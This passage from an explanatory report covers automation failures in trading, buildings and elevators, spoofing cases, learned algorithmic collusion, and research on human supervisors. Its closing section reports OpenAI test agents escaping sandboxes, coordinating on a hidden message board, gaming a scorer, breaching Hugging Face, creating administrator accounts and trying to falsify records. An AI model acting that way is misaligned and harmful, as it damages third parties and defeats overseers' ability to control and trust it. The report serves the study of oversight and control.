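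Price bands can then slow the recovery. If a fund falls from $100 to $60 by mistake and can rise by only 10% before each pause, it will reach $66, then $72.60, and need five pauses before it can get back to $100. If each pause lasts five minutes, the price will be obviously wrong for 25 minutes. The bands protect sellers from one-cent bids, but they also keep buyers from quickly bidding the price back up.

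## Trading programs that manipulate prices or learn to collude

The programs in the 2010 crash moved prices as a side effect of selling, hedging or limiting their holdings. Some traders have built programs to move prices on purpose. In simulations, learning programs have also kept prices favorable to themselves without being programmed to.

### Orders placed to be canceled

Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, which works because other programs read the order book. In the invented book used earlier, the lowest offer is $10.01. Suppose a trader who wants to buy 500 shares at $10.00 places that order, then adds orders to sell 30,000 shares without intending to sell any.

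| Shares wanted | Price | Shares really for sale | Spoofer's sell orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| | $10.03 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| | $10.02 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| | $10.01 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 500 (the spoofer's) | $10.00 | | |
| 4,000 | $9.99 | | |
| 6,000 | $9.98 | | |

The order book now has 46,000 shares for sale and bids for 10,500, up from 16,000 and 10,000. A market maker's program that treats a surplus of sell orders as a sign of falling prices may hurry to sell at $10.00. The trader buys the 500 shares, cancels the orders to sell 30,000 and runs the scheme in reverse to sell at a higher price. A gain of 1 cent a share earns only $5, so the trader needs a program that can repeat the scheme thousands of times. The scheme is also risky because a genuine buyer might take the large orders before the trader cancels them.

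The U.S. Congress outlawed spoofing in 2010. The offense depends on the trader's intent, because honest market makers also cancel orders all day.

### Michael Coscia's decoy

The first detailed test came in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a futures trader's conviction. Coscia had commissioned two programs and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. In one round, he offered five copper contracts slightly above the market price and placed large buy orders at three rising prices just below his offer. The five contracts sold. He then bid for five contracts one price step lower, placed orders to sell 184 contracts, bought his five and canceled the sell orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Tens of thousands of rounds earned him $1.4 million, or well under $100 each.

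Coscia argued in his defense that his orders were real, that anyone could have traded with them, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that he already meant to cancel the large orders when he placed them.

Much of the proof came from the design of the programs. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something "like a decoy" to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other algorithms to react. The software canceled the large orders as soon as any part of them traded, once the small order was complete, or after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds.

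A cautious trader might want the first two rules, and Coscia said that canceling reduced his risk. The third rule is much harder to explain innocently. A market maker that has just sold five contracts usually wants to buy some back at a slightly lower price, so it has little reason to cancel its buy orders then.

His trading records fitted the design.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
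|---|---|---|
| Filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

The Seventh Circuit held that a legitimate order may depend on later events, but that Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade. He received a three-year prison sentence. In 2025 the same court unanimously upheld several more spoofing convictions, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. One defendant had argued that he did not realize spoofing was wrong.

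Coscia's case was unusually easy to prove because a person had written down the cancellation rules and could explain in court who had asked for them.

### Athena's last two seconds

Trading programs can manipulate prices without placing fake orders. The SEC (2014) found that Athena Capital Research, a small New York firm, used a program code-named Gravy to manipulate the closing prices of thousands of Nasdaq stocks between June and December 2009.

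Nasdaq sets each stock's closing price in an auction. When buy orders exceeded sell orders, Athena could agree to sell at the closing price and buy the shares it needed beforehand. For example, if it had to deliver 10,000 shares, it might buy them for an average of $20.02, mostly in the last two seconds, pushing the closing price up to $20.05. Selling at that price would earn it $300. Trades by Athena's program, Gravy, made up more than 70% of Nasdaq volume in the affected stocks in the final seconds.

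Athena wanted every one of these trades, and buying the same shares gradually would have been an ordinary hedge. The evidence of its purpose came from the firm's messages. The Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law quotes a manager's email telling colleagues to "make sure we always do our Gravy with enough size". When Nasdaq sent an automated alert about suspicious trading, Athena's chief technology officer forwarded it and wrote, "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose."

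Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court evaluated the emails. The SEC called this the first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm. It brought the case almost five years after the trading stopped, although Nasdaq's software had flagged the trades at the time.

### Two programs that learn to hold back

Coscia and Athena both intended their programs to give them an advantage over other investors. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* whether learning programs could gain a similar advantage without anyone planning it.

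In the simulated market, two speculators know exactly what an asset will be worth at the end of each period. A market maker sets the price without that information, and other investors trade for reasons of their own. When the speculators buy, they push the price toward the asset's true value, which reduces their profit on each share. The next table applies the model's formulas to an invented share that normally costs $10.00 and will turn out to be worth $11.20. Every 1,000 shares the speculators buy raise the price by 10 cents.

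| | Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $10.80 | $1,600 each |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 3,000 each | $10.60 | $1,800 each |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 3,000 and 4,500 | $10.75 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

Both programs earn more if both hold back, but each can earn still more if only the other does. When both hold back, the price also stays further from the true value, so investors who sell get $10.60 instead of $10.80.

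Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from each order size in each situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last true value and the current true value. With 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes, that makes 46,500 estimates. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

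new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

In the main experiments, α was 0.01 and ρ, the weight on future profit, was 0.95. If the old estimate is $32,000, the trade earns $1,800 and the best estimate in the next situation is also $32,000, the new estimate is $32,002. The program learns slowly because a single result could be luck. At first it picks order sizes at random, but over time it increasingly picks the size with the highest Q. The programs could not communicate, and each pursued only its own profit.

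### Punishment and bad luck

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the programs' profits were about 10% higher than under competition, and about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel. These figures are consistent, since even a perfect cartel would gain only 12.5% in the example above.

The three-quarters figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers limited the programs to order sizes between slightly below the cartel's and slightly above the competitive one. Two programs picking at random from that range would score about 0.7, according to the formulas behind the example.

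The programs' reactions are more convincing evidence of collusion. When the researchers forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period, both traded heavily in the next, which cost both of them money, and then gradually returned to trading less. The programs did not react to a tiny random disturbance to the price, but larger ones set off the same punishment. Without access to the last price, the programs could not detect cheating, and their extra profit fell to zero. Economists have long described human cartels that work this way, and Dou and colleagues call the programs' behavior collusion through "artificial intelligence".

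When random trading is heavy, the last price is useless for detecting cheats, yet the programs still earned more than competitors would. Suppose a program places a large order just as other investors happen to buy too. The price jumps, the program loses heavily, and it lowers its estimate of how well large orders pay and avoids them. If it gets lucky instead, it raises its estimate, places more large orders and soon corrects the error. An estimate that is too low may persist because the program has stopped placing the orders that would correct it, so both programs end up avoiding large orders too much. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". In these conditions, a program did not react when its rival traded more heavily, even though it lost money as a result.

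Both routes made prices less accurate and made it harder to trade without moving them. In the first setting, each program earned about 54 units a period, and the inattentive investors lost about 108. They would have lost most of that even if the programs had not held back. If profits were 10% above the competitive level, holding back caused about 10 of the 108 units lost.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves deny any agreement or intent. His point is strongest against artificial stupidity, where neither program does anything to keep the other in line. Dou and colleagues accept that this route may not count as collusion under the definition in an earlier, influential study of product prices. Investors on the other side of the trades get a worse price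 whether or not it is called collusion.

### From the simulation to a real market

The main experiments had two speculators. When more were added, up to nine, the extra profit generally shrank, as it would for a human cartel. But in *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024) simulated sellers setting product prices and found that changing the number of programs made no significant difference. Securities markets have thousands of participants, but the number that matters for collusion may be small. In the London data described earlier, six firms won 82% of the races.

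Learning time is a bigger obstacle. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to pass a strict test of stability, which required a million periods without any change. At one period a second in a trading day of six and a half hours, that would take between 3 and 8,500 years. Newer methods are much faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two sellers whose programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about two trading days at the same pace. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made cheating for one period unprofitable. But the simulated sellers set product prices under perfectly predictable demand, where cheating is much easier to detect than on a stock exchange.

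A firm can also train its program in a simulator before using it, as hedge funds often do. The program then learns against simulated rivals, but real competitors may have made different choices. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) criticizes earlier product-pricing studies for assuming that rivals set up their programs identically, but reaches much the same conclusions after adjusting for this.

*Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites work by Cont and Xiong on another simulated financial market, where competing market makers learned to keep their spreads above the competitive level. This supports the general idea that trading programs can learn to collude, but it does not replicate the result for speculators.

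Researchers have begun to test language models too. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated auctions in which sellers run by language models colluded more when they could send each other messages. The tendency to collude varied by model, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed the sellers' behavior. Sellers that can exchange messages are more like an ordinary cartel. The survey also warns that a market of naive traders can produce good prices only if their mistakes are independent, and traders that use the same model may well make the same mistakes.

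No confirmed case of learned collusion in securities trading appears to be public, but this is only mildly reassuring because such a case would be hard to recognize. In a simulation, researchers can calculate the competitive order size and compare it with the size of the programs' orders. A regulator looking at real orders does not know the competitive size, and a trader may have many good reasons other than collusion to trade cautiously.

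### Laws that look for intent or agreement

American spoofing law requires proof that a person meant to cancel an order when placing it. A firm might let a learning program place and cancel orders and tell it only to make a profit. If the program learned to spoof, its code would contain no cancellation rule like the one in Coscia's program, and no programmer could testify that the firm had asked for decoy orders. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as test results that staff saw and ignored, so a firm that never examined its program's behavior might be harder to convict than one that did.

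The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent. It covers orders likely to give a false signal about supply or demand, unless the trader can show a legitimate reason. That would fit learned spoofing fairly well, but there is no obvious false signal when a program merely trades less than a competitor would.

Antitrust law also fits poorly. Dou and colleagues point out that enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, and their programs had neither. To ban the outcome itself, regulators would have to tell speculators how much to trade, an amount they could not calculate reliably.

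In February 2026, ESMA issued guidance that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their trading programs. This would help an investigator examine spoofing that a program had learned, because the firm would struggle to give an innocent explanation for it. It would help less with learned collusion, because the firm could truthfully explain that its program placed smaller orders because they were more profitable.

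Regulators could also restrict the programs themselves, for example by limiting their memory. A program with no record of past prices cannot punish a rival. But Dou and colleagues warn that simpler programs may be more prone to the learning bias, so this restriction could increase the collusion that the bias causes.

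## What human supervisors can and cannot do

European rules give trading firms five seconds to alert the staff who monitor their programs. The rules are based on the assumption that those staff can then do something useful, and building owners assume the same of an operator who may have watched a plant run well for months. Whether supervisors can help depends on what they notice, what they still know how to do, and how much harm the system can cause before they act.

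### The tasks that automation leaves

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in process industries such as chemical manufacturing. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator still has to do the tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails.

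Supervisors need practice to take over from software. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overshoot and then overcorrect. Bainbridge argued that these skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only watching the process may perform like a beginner. The expert also takes over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

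Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also worried that later supervisors would lack the experience of the first ones, who had learned by running the plants manually.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

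Even an attentive operator can't check a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Those results may be misleading, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault hides it until it can't compensate any further. For example, a reheat coil can keep a room comfortable while a leaking valve overcools the air.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, with few measurements of its own. She recommended letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift or, if that was impossible, training them on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies instead of set responses. Such training is expensive, and she pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most of it because their operators get the least practice.

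### Experiments on taking over

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided tasks into four successive steps: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given step or took on a later one. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking of people's results. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

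| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what was going on | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three results were statistically significant, and the workload result narrowly missed significance. These correlations measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much worse people did.

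The pattern was much stronger in experiments that compared software that only interpreted information with software that also chose an action. In those experiments, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The risk may therefore begin when software recommends a setpoint, even if a person still carries out the recommendation. But this finding is tentative, because only two of the six experiments in this group measured how well people took over.

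Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch's team chose its studies reasonably, but they doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider different in kind from simple systems. They are probably right that nobody should use these correlations to forecast how a particular plant's staff will cope, but the results still support the direction of Bainbridge's argument.

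Findings from cars are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when the car was partly driving itself. It also reports conflicting findings on whether drivers' workload differed from that in manual driving.

Better displays might help people recover when automation fails. According to slides published by NASA, showing more of what the automation is doing could reduce the harm from failures without losing the benefits, though the slides present this tentatively. Onnasch's team looked for such an effect in its 18 experiments and did not find one, but had too few studies to rule it out.

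### Other work and too many alarms

Complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works, and automation bias means following its wrong advice or missing a problem because it gave no warning. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. A supervisor with no other tasks might therefore watch more closely, but few employers would pay for one, and the half-hour limit on attention would still apply.

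Alarms should direct attention to the right place, but Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people. Detection software might report 535 faults a month in a large building. Handling them at ten minutes each would take an operator 89 hours, or more than two working weeks. Similar overload probably explains why Knight's staff left emails unread and Citigroup's trader dismissed warnings.

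The best recent numbers come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software and running commands on the user's computer. It used to ask permission before most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the longer plans the agent proposed. The high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, because careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were safe.

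Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. As the programmer Simon Willison describes it, 1,053 paid testers used the agent, and the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. According to the software vendor Hyrax, 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after they had seen 50 or more requests. A second program that screened the same commands blocked 89% of them, regardless of session length.

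Anthropic was arguing for its new default, in which the screening program replaces most of the approval requests. Paid testers may also care less about a damaged computer than its owner would, and a fair comparison has to include the harmless commands the screening program blocks. But these objections don't easily explain why testers got worse as the requests accumulated. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue" and mentions a setting that turns off every request. A user who chooses that setting to avoid interruptions also loses the few requests that matter.

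### Checking work that looks finished

A supervisor also has to recognize bad work when nothing signals a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it contained a defect that the test did not detect. The researchers told participants beforehand that passing the test did not guarantee correct code.

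| Hidden defects that participants found and fixed | Share |
|---|---|
| First round | 27.8% |
| Second round, after seeing their earlier results | 51.4% |
| Beginners in the programming language | 16.7% |
| Intermediate programmers | 39.1% |
| Advanced programmers | 57.1% |
| Task straight after a visible failure | 50% |
| One correct task in between | 9.1% |

The last figure is based on one success in 11 attempts by six people, so the true rate could be much higher. If the effect is real, people are careful only briefly after a visible failure.

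Confidence was a poor guide to success, since participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. When they fixed it, they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes otherwise, and more of that time not typing. An employer who judged supervisors by clicks and keystrokes would therefore reward those who miss defects.

Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents did not. This fits Bainbridge's view that supervisors need to be good at the task itself. Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said their coding skills were getting rusty because an AI now wrote everything.

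A clearer record of a software agent's work may not be enough for supervisors to judge it accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the standard display of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

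People who use agents at work also have their own goals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the same person has to use the agent, grant it permission, check its accuracy and foresee the side effects. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had competing tasks like these.

Users seem to adapt by checking less often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic usage data in which experienced users let the agent work without approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5%. That may be a sensible use of limited attention. Less reassuringly, 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, but only 67% did on complex tasks.

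### What happens in thirteen minutes

Suppose a supervisor takes two minutes to notice a fault, ten to diagnose it and one to shut the system down. The next table compares this 13-minute response with two faster ones. In one, an alarm sounds within five seconds and the supervisor shuts the system down without diagnosing the fault. In the other, an automatic stop acts within a hundredth of a second.

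| Pace of decisions | Person, 13 minutes | Alarm and person, 65 seconds | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five minutes | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | Almost always 0 |
| One a second | 780 | 65 | Usually 0 |
| 1,000 a second | 780,000 | 65,000 | 10 |

Most of the saving in the middle column comes from skipping the diagnosis. Supervisors can skip it only if they are allowed to stop the system before they understand the fault, and if stopping it is safe.

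The number of decisions matters less than the time before serious harm. A person can prevent the harm only if

detection + diagnosis + shutdown < time until serious harm

In an ordinary office, a few bad setpoints waste energy and make people uncomfortable, so an operator usually has time to correct them. Elevator dispatching software also works slowly enough for a person to follow, but a car that leaves a floor with its doors open can kill someone within seconds. In the Madison Avenue accident, a mechanic had apparently left a jumper wire in place, and nobody could have stopped the car in time.

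Knight built up unwanted positions at an average of $148 million a minute. If it had stopped after 13 minutes, it would have held about $1.9 billion of them and, at its actual rate of loss, lost around $133 million. Stopping after 65 seconds would have reduced the loss to around $11 million. A person can therefore reduce the damage from a fast trading program, but only an automatic limit can keep it small.

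Bainbridge made much the same distinction in 1983. She thought manual shutdown was acceptable if a process could run for several minutes while the operator worked out what was wrong, but that failures developing within seconds needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the possible harm was unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

People still have work to do after an automatic stop. An elevator's safety chain can hold the car between two floors, but people have to get the passengers out. After a trading program stops, somebody has to decide what to do with the shares it has already bought. These tasks usually allow more time than the stop itself, so they suit people better.

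Designers can also make software wait for people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 working agent systems in which 68% of the systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other needed 39.2%, so an owner can't tell from accuracy alone how much review a system will need.

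### Switching off a program that was right

Supervisors also make the mistake of intervening when software is working properly. Knight's technicians removed the new code from seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She connected this with the value people place on their skills, and the operators may have been keeping in practice for a real emergency. She also cited an experiment in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

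Even a good supervisor will often be wrong to intervene if the program rarely makes mistakes. Suppose the program makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them bad. A supervisor who recognizes 80% of the bad decisions and mistakes 5% of the good ones for bad will block 8 bad decisions and about 50 good ones, so about six in seven interventions will be wrong.

In this example, the supervisor still does more good than harm if a bad decision is more than about six times as harmful as a needless intervention. The harm from a needless intervention depends on what takes over. Operators at Google could return a data center to its old rules, which were less efficient but safe. In Luo and colleagues' two trials, the old rules used 10–15% more energy than the learning program, so mistakenly switching back for a day would have wasted roughly that share of the day's energy. A market maker that disconnects needlessly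 may be left holding shares whose price is falling.

Owners can reduce both kinds of error by making sure the fallback is safe and causes little loss or disruption. A supervisor who knows that a false alarm will do little harm has less reason to hesitate, and the owner has less reason to discourage interventions. The fallback should also have a time limit, like any other override.

### Reasons to keep a person in charge

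One reason is that a person or company must be legally responsible, since a program can't answer to a regulator or compensate an injured passenger. But it may be better to hold the company that chose the software and its limits responsible than the employee watching the screen. Blaming that employee for failing to stop 780,000 decisions would punish someone for the designer's mistake and give the company less reason to install an automatic limit. Bainbridge made the related point that if operators merely carry out a computer's instructions, the computer could just as well be connected to the equipment directly.

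People are also useful in situations that nobody planned for. An operator who has never seen a particular fault may still recognize that the smell of smoke in a server room is a sign of trouble. Bainbridge thought it ironic that companies train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on them to fill the gaps in those procedures. Operators can fill gaps only if they understand the plant and have enough time and the authority to depart from the instructions.

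Changing the objective depends much less on speed. A building manager may want a different objective for the elevators during an evacuation, and has time to choose it in advance. The occupants of the Indiana house, uncomfortable at a temperature they had requested themselves, could tell they wanted a different setpoint without having to understand the program. The Colorado customers whose utility locked their thermostats also knew they wanted a different setpoint, but they couldn't change it for several hours.

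## Does the record carry over to AI agents?

Several writers have used trading crashes, or how companies manage employees, to argue about how much people can safely delegate to AI agents. Readers can now compare those arguments with a detailed case from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

### Lessons that writers have drawn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the 2010 flash crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. Grossi (2016), in a review also titled *Superintelligence*, quotes his point that an algorithm "just does what it does", even when the result looks absurd to the people watching. The fund company's program is a good example, since it kept selling 9% of recent volume while prices collapsed. Bostrom also describes the automatic five-second pause, so the crash shows automation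 limiting harm as well as causing it. Grossi concludes that many simple programs acting together might be as dangerous as a single superintelligent one. The crash is evidence only about the danger from simple programs, because no very capable program took part.

The military analyst Paul Scharre, in *Army of None*, asks whether autonomous weapons could start a "flash war". According to a review by AI and Faith, he compares them with high-frequency trading because both involve fast contests between adversaries in complex surroundings. In Foreign Policy (2018), he acknowledged the comparison's main weakness, which is that regulators manage flash crashes with circuit breakers and battlefields have none. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that armed forces model safeguards for their AI systems on the circuit breakers for individual shares. But an exchange can pause trading in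 a share because all its traders accept its rules. Two hostile armies have no exchange, so each would have to trust the other to pause.

An article in Defense One (2015) draws a different lesson, that a person who takes part in each decision works as a "human circuit breaker". Its example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Petrov had minutes to think and could ask radar operators for a second reading. The pause in E-mini trading supports a different remedy, because it took effect automatically in a market that moved too fast for a person to decide.

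*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) starts from the economics and law of people who act for others. An employer can reward good work, monitor it and punish misconduct. Kolt argues that all three methods may fail with AI agents, because rewards may not change how a program pursues its goal, its actions may be too fast or too strange to monitor, and nobody can fine it. The trading record partly resolves the problem of punishment, since the SEC could fine Knight for what its router did. That fits the standard summary of American agency law, which Kolt quotes and which treats programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". His doubt about monitoring is harder to answer, because Knight's failure lasted 45 minutes.

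Timothy B. Lee is more optimistic in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. Companies already delegate work to people who may have their own aims. They give each person access only to what the job requires, review important work before it takes effect and introduce changes gradually. Lee thinks limiting access works even better with software, because a company can create a new copy of an agent for each task and confine it to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The company can then check the result instead of watching the agent closely. He also doubts that competition will force companies to give up review. A factory takes months to build, for example, so a week spent studying the plans adds little delay.

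That argument works for factories but not for trading, where an order takes effect almost immediately and many firms stopped approving individual orders long ago. Lee himself got tired of a coding agent's requests for permission and gave it blanket approval for many common commands. One of his readers objected that a sandbox works only if the agent isn't capable enough to break out of it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

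OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended most agents to work alone and without internet access.

The trouble began earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that lacked something they needed for a task started leaving notes for one another in May, in a service meant only for downloading software. They also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. According to OpenAI's technical account, a monitoring alert on June 27 led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' heavy use knocked the service out. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase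 the notes, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the following days for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. They found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13, averaging nearly ten a minute. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

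About six weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the attack, so speed does not explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner, although no supervisor could have read ten messages a minute for five days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating. In this respect, the case is more like Knight, where 97 emails went unread, than the flash crash.

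### Comparing the systems feature by feature

Five features make the older systems easier to control, although none of the three has all of them in every situation.

| Feature | Building controls | Elevators | Trading programs | General AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of possible actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measurable objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Known safe state | Often | Yes | No | Depends on the task |
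| Limit enforced outside the program | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the firm connects it | Yes, but the agent can look for a way around it |
| No model of its supervisors | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |

**Possible actions.** Luo's cooling program set 12 values, a dispatcher chooses a car, and a trading program sends, changes or cancels orders. Engineers can put limits on each of these actions, although the managers of the cooling plants found even that hard. There is no comparable list of actions for an agent that can run commands on a computer. In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent gained full control of the machine it was using and changed the time from there. Someone would have had to anticipate this to forbid it in advance. An owner can limit an agent's possible actions by giving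 it only a few tools, but then it can do fewer of the jobs it was bought to do.

**Objectives.** The agents in the July test had a fully measurable objective, a passing score, but that did not protect anyone. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject flags obtained this way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions online. On either account, the agents were pursuing the score rather than the skill it was supposed to measure.

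Luo's program did something milder when it exploited a disagreement between two thermometers. A more capable program can find more discrepancies like this, and training can reinforce exploiting them. OpenAI found that one agent, told to recreate a piece of software, had obtained the original and copied it. The training system gave the agent a high reward.

A measurable objective can also leave out most of what the owner cares about. Kolt discusses an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website in a few months. Anyone can check whether the agent has succeeded, but the instruction does not mention fraud.

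**Safe states.** A stopped elevator car with its brake on is safe for nearly everyone, and a cooling plant can return to its old rules. Trading has no equally safe state. Disconnecting Knight's router sooner would still have left the firm with a large unwanted position, which could lose value even with no program running. Firms run software without a safe state, but they need enough capital to survive the losses.

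An agent drafting a memo can safely stop at any moment, but one that has made half of a company's payments is in a situation closer to Knight's, because stopping does not undo what it has already done. After OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, its staff still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disable 311 storage areas used for messages and rebuild a group of servers.

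The agents also lacked an acceptable way to give up. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, which the test's designers had included by accident. A thermostat connected to a broken boiler also keeps calling for heat, but it can't look for other ways to get it.

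**Outside limits.** The sandboxes were an independent check. They failed because many of them relied on the same software service, which had security flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. This was a common-cause failure, much like the one Molema feared in identical elevator channels.

A capable AI agent also differs in kind from an elevator dispatching program, which can't search for a way around the door contacts. A mechanic at Madison Avenue apparently bypassed them with a piece of wire. An agent has the program's speed and some of the mechanic's ability to find a bypass, which makes engineers' calculations for safety devices less reliable. A check that fails in one situation out of 1,000 works 99.9% of the time if situations arise by chance, but a program that tries all 1,000 will find the failure.

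OpenAI concludes that companies need several independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, and should not assume that any one of them is fully reliable. It still recommends giving each program as little access as possible, so the breach does not refute Lee's main principle. But the breach is strong evidence against his suggestion that a company can leave a sandboxed agent unwatched until it finishes.

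**Models of supervisors.** Coscia's programs exploited other traders' reactions but were not designed to deal with compliance staff. The agents at OpenAI read the research paper about their own test and planned around the scorer it described. Some deliberately ended their runs so that other agents could learn how the scoring worked, and some tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false output in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all of it small in scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use.

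In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. They also misunderstood the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found its flag, so attacking Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. That is only slightly reassuring, because their mistake is why they kept going. The older systems offer little guidance here, because an inspector who opens an elevator door to test the contact does not have to consider whether the elevator behaves differently during inspections.

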